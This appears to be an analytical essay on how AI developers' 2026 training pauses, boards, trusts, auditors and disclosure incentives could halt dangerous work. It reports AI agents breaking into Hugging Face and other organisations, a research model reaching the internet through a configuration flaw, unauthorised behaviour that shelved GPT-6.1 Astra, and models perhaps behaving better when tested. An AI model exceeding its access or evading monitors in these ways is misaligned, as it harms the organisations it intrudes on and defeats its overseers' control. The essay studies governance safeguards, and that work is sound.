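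| OpenAI, July: agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training, after OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July and August: the break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run, once new security requirements were in place; some smaller runs stayed on hold | OpenAI |
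| OpenAI, 7 August: Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Varied by job; the model came out 27 days later | Release on 3 September, on OpenAI's own tests of the model and its safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 20 September: a research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Both, after OpenAI tested its defences and fixed the flaws it found | The Tribune |
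| OpenAI, by 28 September: concerns about unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | KTVU; Exame |
| Anthropic, July: models had broken into three organisations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Evaluations, under stricter rules | Anthropic; Exame |
| Meta, by September: safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | ETV Bharat |
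| Anthropic, November: safeguards below its new standard, no incident | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Still on hold; Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied | WPXI |

Press reports date the start of the September pause to either the 2nd or the 20th. OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by The Tribune, that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

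### How Astra passed the Critical threshold

Astra is the best test of OpenAI's framework because the halt clause did apply to it. The framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to write the standard and decide whether Astra met it within the same few weeks. It continued some Astra work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The clause slowed development but did not bring the full stop that a reader of the framework might have expected.

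Astra was expensive to make. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was built on OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. When OpenAI paused parts of the work in August, it said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Deciding on release before the new safeguards were finished makes it harder to treat the outcome of the later tests as open.

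OpenAI supported the release with test results. In tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this first layer of protection, though OpenAI had other layers behind it. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, run without production safeguards, Sol tried to compromise systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

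A model that scores zero for misbehaviour in testing may still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in none of 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar runs would contain about 10,000 cases. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The caveat was right, but a board would have needed it before the release.

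### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI probably resumed its largest run too soon. It restarted on 28 August because its new security requirements were in place, and 23 days later a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, but the research environment it had just told the public it had made safer still had a basic fault.

OpenAI gathered better evidence the second time. It had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape. The company fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. It reported no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. This result is useful, but it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

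OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour is stronger evidence that a condition for stopping can hold. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the reported decision, so customers waited perhaps about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. It matters a great deal whether the newer model fixed the problem or OpenAI relaxed its standard. An outsider would need results for both models on the same tests to tell.

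More such decisions may be coming. According to Exame, employees told Axios that some unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has promised to stop on those terms.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

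Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In August, it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model because it now required a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage.

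The delay came with other changes. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from work on the models' abilities to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover part of the lost time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones.

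Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Safety and security research is exempt from Anthropic's wait, so the company has to decide which projects count as safety or security research. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14-day wait or saw the original November date for the delayed training.

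Anthropic mentioned the delay in its registration statement on 26 October, a month before the essay. Companies can be sued for false statements to investors, so this disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real. It also makes the delay look less like a response to later criticism. But in October Anthropic referred to a delay of "more than a month" and to protecting its models from theft, and it didn't publicly describe the delay as an example of pacing until November.

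Some critics mainly object that six weeks is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that very low risk would require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. On that view, most of the danger would remain even if the six-week promise were fully kept.

### What halting cost

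OpenAI's permanent safeguards may cost more than its pauses. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If the monitored work cost $1 billion a year, monitoring would add $200 million a year, while leaving the same computers idle for two weeks would waste about $38 million. The $38 million excludes lost progress, and it would be lower if the company used some of the computers for other work, but an investor should ask about both costs.

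The revenue figures show no obvious loss from pausing training. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because customers disliked some of its models and Astra was impressive. So OpenAI seems to have gained on Anthropic despite pausing training twice that quarter. But the September pause came too late to affect these results much, and slower training might reduce sales months later.

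If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models and every new model arrived six weeks late, its revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower, or about $2.6 billion lower in a quarter like the third. This is a rough upper limit on the loss from the delay. The real loss should be much smaller, because some growth comes from customers finding new uses for existing models and smaller research projects continue during the delay.

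Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global stock indexes, according to Tech Trenches. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since October. Judging by the price, though, they do not seem to have regarded six weeks as a disaster.

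How much progress a company gives up by stopping depends on how fast it was moving as well as how long it stops. METR, which spent several weeks examining Anthropic's work, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-week stop gives up about as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year before. The faster pace also leaves safety researchers with more to catch up on.

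### Real sacrifice or damage control

The main evidence that companies will stop even when it sets them back is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delays. No outsider is known to have forced OpenAI's decision, and Anthropic delayed training without an incident prompting it. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of a competitive advantage, though he was defending the company's record when he wrote this.

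The events of summer 2026 better support the opposite view, that companies stop briefly and only after exposure. OpenAI paused after announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already detected. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of the reported halts lasted weeks, and nobody has identified one in which a company stayed stopped while a rival took its customers.

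In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act. That fits OpenAI too. The companies have shown that they will stop for a few weeks when they have a specific fault to repair and can expect to resume, but not that they would abandon a profitable model if the fault could not be repaired. OpenAI came closest with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a replacement ready within two months.

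Outsiders also can't tell from the record how often companies ignore danger signs. Halting work six times in a year would be a fairly good response to eight serious danger signs but a poor one to 80. Outsiders see announced halts and exposed incidents, but not the worrying test result that a manager explained away before any harm occurred.

There were certainly more incidents than halts. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI ignored nearly all of the incidents, since one pause can deal with the cause of many, and some may have been minor. But regulators care about how often a serious danger sign leads to a halt, which can't be worked out from a list of halts alone.

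OpenAI could provide part of the answer, because its 30-minute rule for security alarms should leave a record of each alarm. The company could publish how many alarms went off, how many of them staff dismissed in time, how many led to a pause, and how many of the dismissed alarms later proved real. An outside evaluator would have to check that the company had not raised the threshold for triggering an alarm.

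### Writing a condition that is hard to evade

A condition is hardest to evade if work stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. In Larkfield's example, training should wait if the tests are late, inconclusive or suspiciously easy, even if the head of security cannot prove that the model can break into networks. Anthropic applied something like this rule to Claude Opus 4 when it used stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

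The company should schedule the test based on the model's progress and not begin the next stage until it has the result. Anthropic told investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Under this rule, if the company ran short of time to test, it would delay the model instead of shortening the test. The rule also has to cover training and internal use.

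Larkfield should write the conditions for restarting at the same time as the conditions for stopping. "Security improvements are complete" is too weak, because the people who want to resume can decide what counts as complete. A better condition would require an outside team to attack the repaired system for a fixed period and someone other than the project's managers to accept the results. OpenAI's September pause partly met the first requirement, but OpenAI used its own agents for the attacks instead of an outside team.

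Any company needs to revise its rules as it learns. To prevent companies from using revisions to avoid their commitments, a looser rule could apply only to models whose training has not begun, while a stricter rule applies immediately. If Anthropic had followed this practice in 2025, it could not have narrowed its security standard for a model that was nearly ready for release.

An exception for rivals' behaviour should name the rival and the evidence, require an outsider to confirm both, and expire after a few months. If the exception had no expiry date, a company could keep using weaker safeguards long after the rival had improved its own.

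A rigid threshold can still trigger a halt by mistake. If Larkfield's model gets into five practice networks because of a fault in the test, a long halt would waste money and delay useful safety work. Larkfield could let an outside reviewer waive the halt if the reviewer publishes the reason and the original result. Under such a rule, training might stop if the model gets into five of 50 networks or the test is more than a week late, and resume only after an independent team has spent 30 days trying and failing to defeat the new safeguards. The chief executive could still break the rule, but its specific terms would keep her from claiming she had followed it.

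## Checking whether the board can stop the work

Larkfield's chief executive can break her own stopping rule unless someone has the power to overrule her. In most companies, only the board of directors does. It can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so formally it can stop any project. To judge whether a board could do so in practice, an outsider should ask whether it hears about danger signs in time, whether it has the authority to order a halt, who can remove its members, and who pays them.

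Larkfield's board does badly on all four. It hears about the alarming runs six weeks late, from the executive whose launch is at stake. No rule gives it the power to halt training without her consent. Suppose also that two investors hold most of the votes, and that the directors are paid mainly in shares that will rise if the launch succeeds. Fixing only one of these problems wouldn't help much, because a well-informed board that the investors can quickly replace will still hesitate to stop the work.

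### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board seemed unusually well placed to stop the company. A non-profit controlled the business, so investors could not vote the directors out. The directors also had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. The outside directors owned no shares in the company.

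Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

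The directors did not explain further, even to their staff. On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Investors pressed for Altman's return, but talks failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

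On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of roughly $1 billion of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees could have signed to save the sale, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board wouldn't say what he had done, and the signatures don't show which reason mattered most.

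Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The share sale went ahead.

Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's legal right to dismiss Altman. The board had to reinstate him because the staff could leave and continue the same work at Microsoft, which already had the computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If a halt drives the researchers to another company, the project continues there.

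The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a halt over a danger sign. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded, according to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, that the board had not acted because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff would have much less to accept if directors showed them a worrying test result and stopped one training run for 30 days than if directors dismissed a popular chief executive without explanation. Directors could also write the explanation in advance and make sure that a senior manager would carry out the order.

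But the financial pressure on staff has grown. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

The board may also have had trouble getting information. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, responded by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusions. If Toner is right, the board could not have judged a danger sign properly even with the staff's support.

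### What OpenAI's foundation can order now

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so investors still can't vote them out.

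The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in court in return for conditions on how OpenAI governs itself. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and can order safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

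These terms also cover who reports to the committee and how independent it is. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get. Within a year of the reorganisation, the foundation also had to have at least one other director who wasn't on the company's board.

Most of the people supervising the company can still sit on its board. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly every foundation director is also on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. The second claim is slightly too strong, since Taylor and D'Angelo got their seats in the 2023 settlement. A critic whom Fortune quotes argues that the directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, so a later, less friendly board could use its powers again, though he expects nothing drastic from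 the current one.

The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, not training or internal use. It can review how OpenAI develops its models, but that power doesn't cover an internal evaluation like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which needs no release. An investor could ask OpenAI whether the committee ordered any of the 2026 pauses or only heard about them afterwards. The attorneys general could ask for the committee's power to be extended to training.

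Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, tried to undo the reorganisation in court. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

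For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's promises. California's attorney general has already sued the company over safety, but only after the harm at Hugging Face.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes it as an attempt to make sure that AI develops safely and responsibly.

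The trust gained the power to appoint directors in stages and used it slowly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the trust would be entitled to elect three of the board's five directors by that November. By the middle of 2025 it had chosen only two, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, and the right to appoint a director gives no protection while the seat is empty.

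The founders' power comes from a special share, which Anthropic described in its registration statement of October 2026. The company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | General matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
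| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't agree, its votes follow the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three of his co-founders to outvote the other shareholders.

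Each founder owned between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion, so they would still have a good reason to care about the price. They would keep their say over the Class F share even if they gave away 98%, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

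The founders' majority can end after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, says another 450 days must then pass, for a total of about 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, based on the October filing, says the process takes about three years. Anyone relying on either figure should check the company's charter.

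Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei is ignoring a serious danger sign. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't order a halt themselves. They also can't dismiss him directly, but they can ask the four directors they elected to act, and replace any who refuse. Those four directors are a majority of the seven-member board, so they could dismiss Amodei or order him to stop training. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove these directors.

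The founders have another way to resist. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. As at OpenAI in 2023, the outcome of a serious dispute could therefore depend on the staff, many of whom own shares. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders.

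Some fears about the trust now seem less serious. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* largely drops an earlier concern that shareholders might misuse their right to enforce the trust's rules in court. The change is based on an unverified claim that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its rules.

The trust's expertise is a bigger problem. Its four members in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a test result themselves depend on Anthropic to tell them when to worry. They would be harder to mislead if they employed technical staff whom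 Anthropic couldn't dismiss.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board's nominations and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. Amodei is the chief executive's sister, so an investor might reasonably ask her to step aside when the committee considers who should supervise him.

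### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reported that the company had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, after planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The $83 price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The banks running the sale could buy up to 147 million more shares, which would increase the total raised from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

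Anthropic's new shareholders cannot make the company halt work or resume it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns them its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term value. The founders and the trust can ignore investors who want a faster launch as well as those who think the company is taking too much risk.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he could replace every director if the board ordered a halt he opposed. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, so they could do the same only if they both agreed to it. Anthropic's founders can replace only three of seven directors, so its board should find it easier to oppose them.

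Founders who don't have to listen to shareholders may ignore warnings for a long time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise them at annual meetings. Investors seem willing to accept this risk. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years.

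### The duty to hear bad news

Directors who avoid learning about danger signs run a legal risk. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors have a duty to set up a system for learning of serious risks and to act on its warnings. This oversight duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors.

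Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. To hold directors liable, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Poor judgement isn't enough, and for two decades courts dismissed nearly all such claims at an early stage.

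*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such results. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and passed inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show that the directors had tried to oversee a risk that was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. It let the case proceed, and the parties later settled for a reported $60 million.

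By the same reasoning, a developer's directors couldn't rely on the company having a safety team. They would need a way to learn what the team had found.

In the Boeing case, the court applied the duty to an engineering failure. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and that managers had no duty to pass safety complaints to the directors. The board took more than three weeks to hold a call about the first crash, and attendance was optional.

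In September 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the central claims against Boeing's directors to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it, and the directors paid nothing. The money went to Boeing because shareholders in such a lawsuit sue on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. The settlement was little more than 1% of the roughly $20 billion that grounding the aircraft cost the company.

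A board's safety committee can meet regularly and still not hear what the engineers know. Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, and a month later a group of experts appointed by the US government reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety.

Larkfield's board could reduce this risk by requiring the tester's own report of any sandbox escape to reach a named committee within two days, and by recording its response in the minutes. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, so minutes and other formal board papers are now often the best evidence shareholders can get.

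The oversight duty still gives only limited protection against AI disasters. Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal duties, such as food or aviation safety rules, than for taking a bad business risk. Where the law sets few rules for AI, a director who hears the warning and approves the launch anyway may escape liability. Shareholders also usually sue after the harm, when it is too late to halt the work.

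### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

As public benefit corporations, OpenAI Group and Anthropic must take account of the people they affect, but under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce this duty. A hospital that suffered a break-in by Larkfield's model could sue for its losses under other laws, but not for the directors' failure to consider the hospital's interests.

Shareholders who sue must also together own a minimum stake. In a private company, this is 2% of the shares. In a listed company, it is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At the offering price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would qualify, whereas 2% of the company would have cost more than $20 billion. The listing has therefore made it possible for many more investors to sue, including a charity with a modest endowment.

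Shareholders would find it difficult to win a lawsuit against the board. If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, the law treats them as having balanced competing interests properly unless no person of sound judgement would have approved the decision. A board that read the test results and decided to continue would probably meet that standard. Most shareholders also gain from a successful launch, so they have little reason to sue over a danger to other people until it lowers the share price.

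Outsiders therefore have to find other legal grounds. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

The legal form is more useful to directors who want to stop, because it helps them defend a halt that loses money. It adds little risk for directors who act recklessly.

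There is little evidence that these companies behave better. Many American states require benefit corporations, a similar kind of company, to publish regular reports on the good they do. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations he checked had complied. Most were small businesses with few lawyers, so Anthropic and OpenAI would probably do better, but the study shows that companies may ignore a duty nobody enforces.

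A company can also give up its public benefit status. Musk's xAI did so in May 2024, and few people knew until CNBC reported it in August 2025. An investor who values Anthropic's public purpose should check whose votes the company would need to drop that status.

### What studies of boards and pay have found

The way a company pays its chief executive may affect how much risk she accepts. A stock option gives her the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, often the price on the day she receives the option. Suppose Larkfield's shares cost $100, and a risky launch is equally likely to send them to $150 or $50. A shareholder would gain nothing on average. An executive with an option to buy at $100 would make $50 if the launch succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, an average gain of $25.

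In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak tested whether option pay is linked to safety problems, using data on 386 chief executives who ran large companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. Companies that gave their chief executives more of their pay in options had more product recalls. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer. It may therefore be weaker at AI companies still run by their founders, though other executives there may hold options too.

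In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Kaitlin Wowak and three colleagues examined 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 companies from 2002 to 2013. Companies with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35% reduction that implies a fall from about 80 days to 52. They also announced 120% more recalls of the least serious kind, where managers have more freedom to decide. They may have recalled products that other companies would have left on sale, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that their products were worse.

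The status of risk managers also seems to matter. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses and performed better during it. Amazon's framework, which sends danger signs to the head of the team developing the model, would score low on such an index.

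None of these studies can show what would happen if Larkfield changed its board or its pay. Companies choose both, and those choices may reflect something else that affects safety. Fast-growing companies may grant more stock options and also launch more untested products, and well-run companies may be quicker both to appoint women to their boards and to recall faulty devices. The researchers could adjust for differences they measured, such as company size, but not for those they couldn't measure.

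Recalls also differ from halts at AI companies. They concern products already on sale, often after customers have complained, and a regulator is watching. A halt in training may have to happen before any customer complains. I would therefore use the pay study as a reason to check the chief executive's contract, but not to predict the size of any effect. It would also be a mistake to expect appointing one woman to bring a warning 28 days sooner. Larkfield's board could remove the worst incentive at little cost by extending the chief executive's option dates and bonus targets by the length of any halt.

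### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

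A board committee and an auditor could help with the problem at Blue Bell and Boeing, where managers knew of dangers that the directors never discussed. They would help much less if the committee could only give advice or the auditor reported to the chief executive.

Financial auditing shows why it matters who hires and pays a reviewer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason not to upset Enron's managers. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors hire, pay and oversee their auditors. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

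AI companies could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law. An independent committee would choose the safety auditor, who would see training and internal use as well as finished models. The auditor would report danger signs to the committee before telling the managers. The committee would also need written authority to stop a training run, because an auditor's warning is of little use to directors who can only pass it on to the chief executive.

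## Judging whether a firm will disclose bad news

A well-designed committee can get the tester's report to Larkfield's directors, but the directors still have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. An old argument in economics implies that they have little choice, because outsiders will treat silence as a sign of bad news.

### Why silence should fail

Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and would expect a score of 25 from them. Developers between 25 and 50 would then publish too, lowering the average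 for the rest to 12.5. This would continue until every developer with a score above 0 had published.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If unravelling worked perfectly, a regulator would only have to punish lies.

Real markets unravel only partly. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Alan Mathios, 2000) examined salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. All the low-fat dressings had already carried labels voluntarily, but most of the fattier ones had not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so buyers had apparently not assumed the worst about them before.

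*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports the same weakness in a laboratory game. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers guessed too high when they saw nothing. The guessers improved when they learned the true number after each round. An AI company's customers rarely get that kind of feedback about what the company hid.

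### When silence pays

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can stop even if buyers reason perfectly, because they may not know whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or has no result to show.

Take 200 developers, of which 100 have test results and 100 don't. The 100 without results must stay silent, and their average score is 50. Among the others, developers that score below some threshold t also stay silent. There are t of them, with an average score of t/2. Buyers therefore value a silent developer at

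(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which earns it t, and by staying silent. Setting the two equal gives

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0

t = 100(√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4

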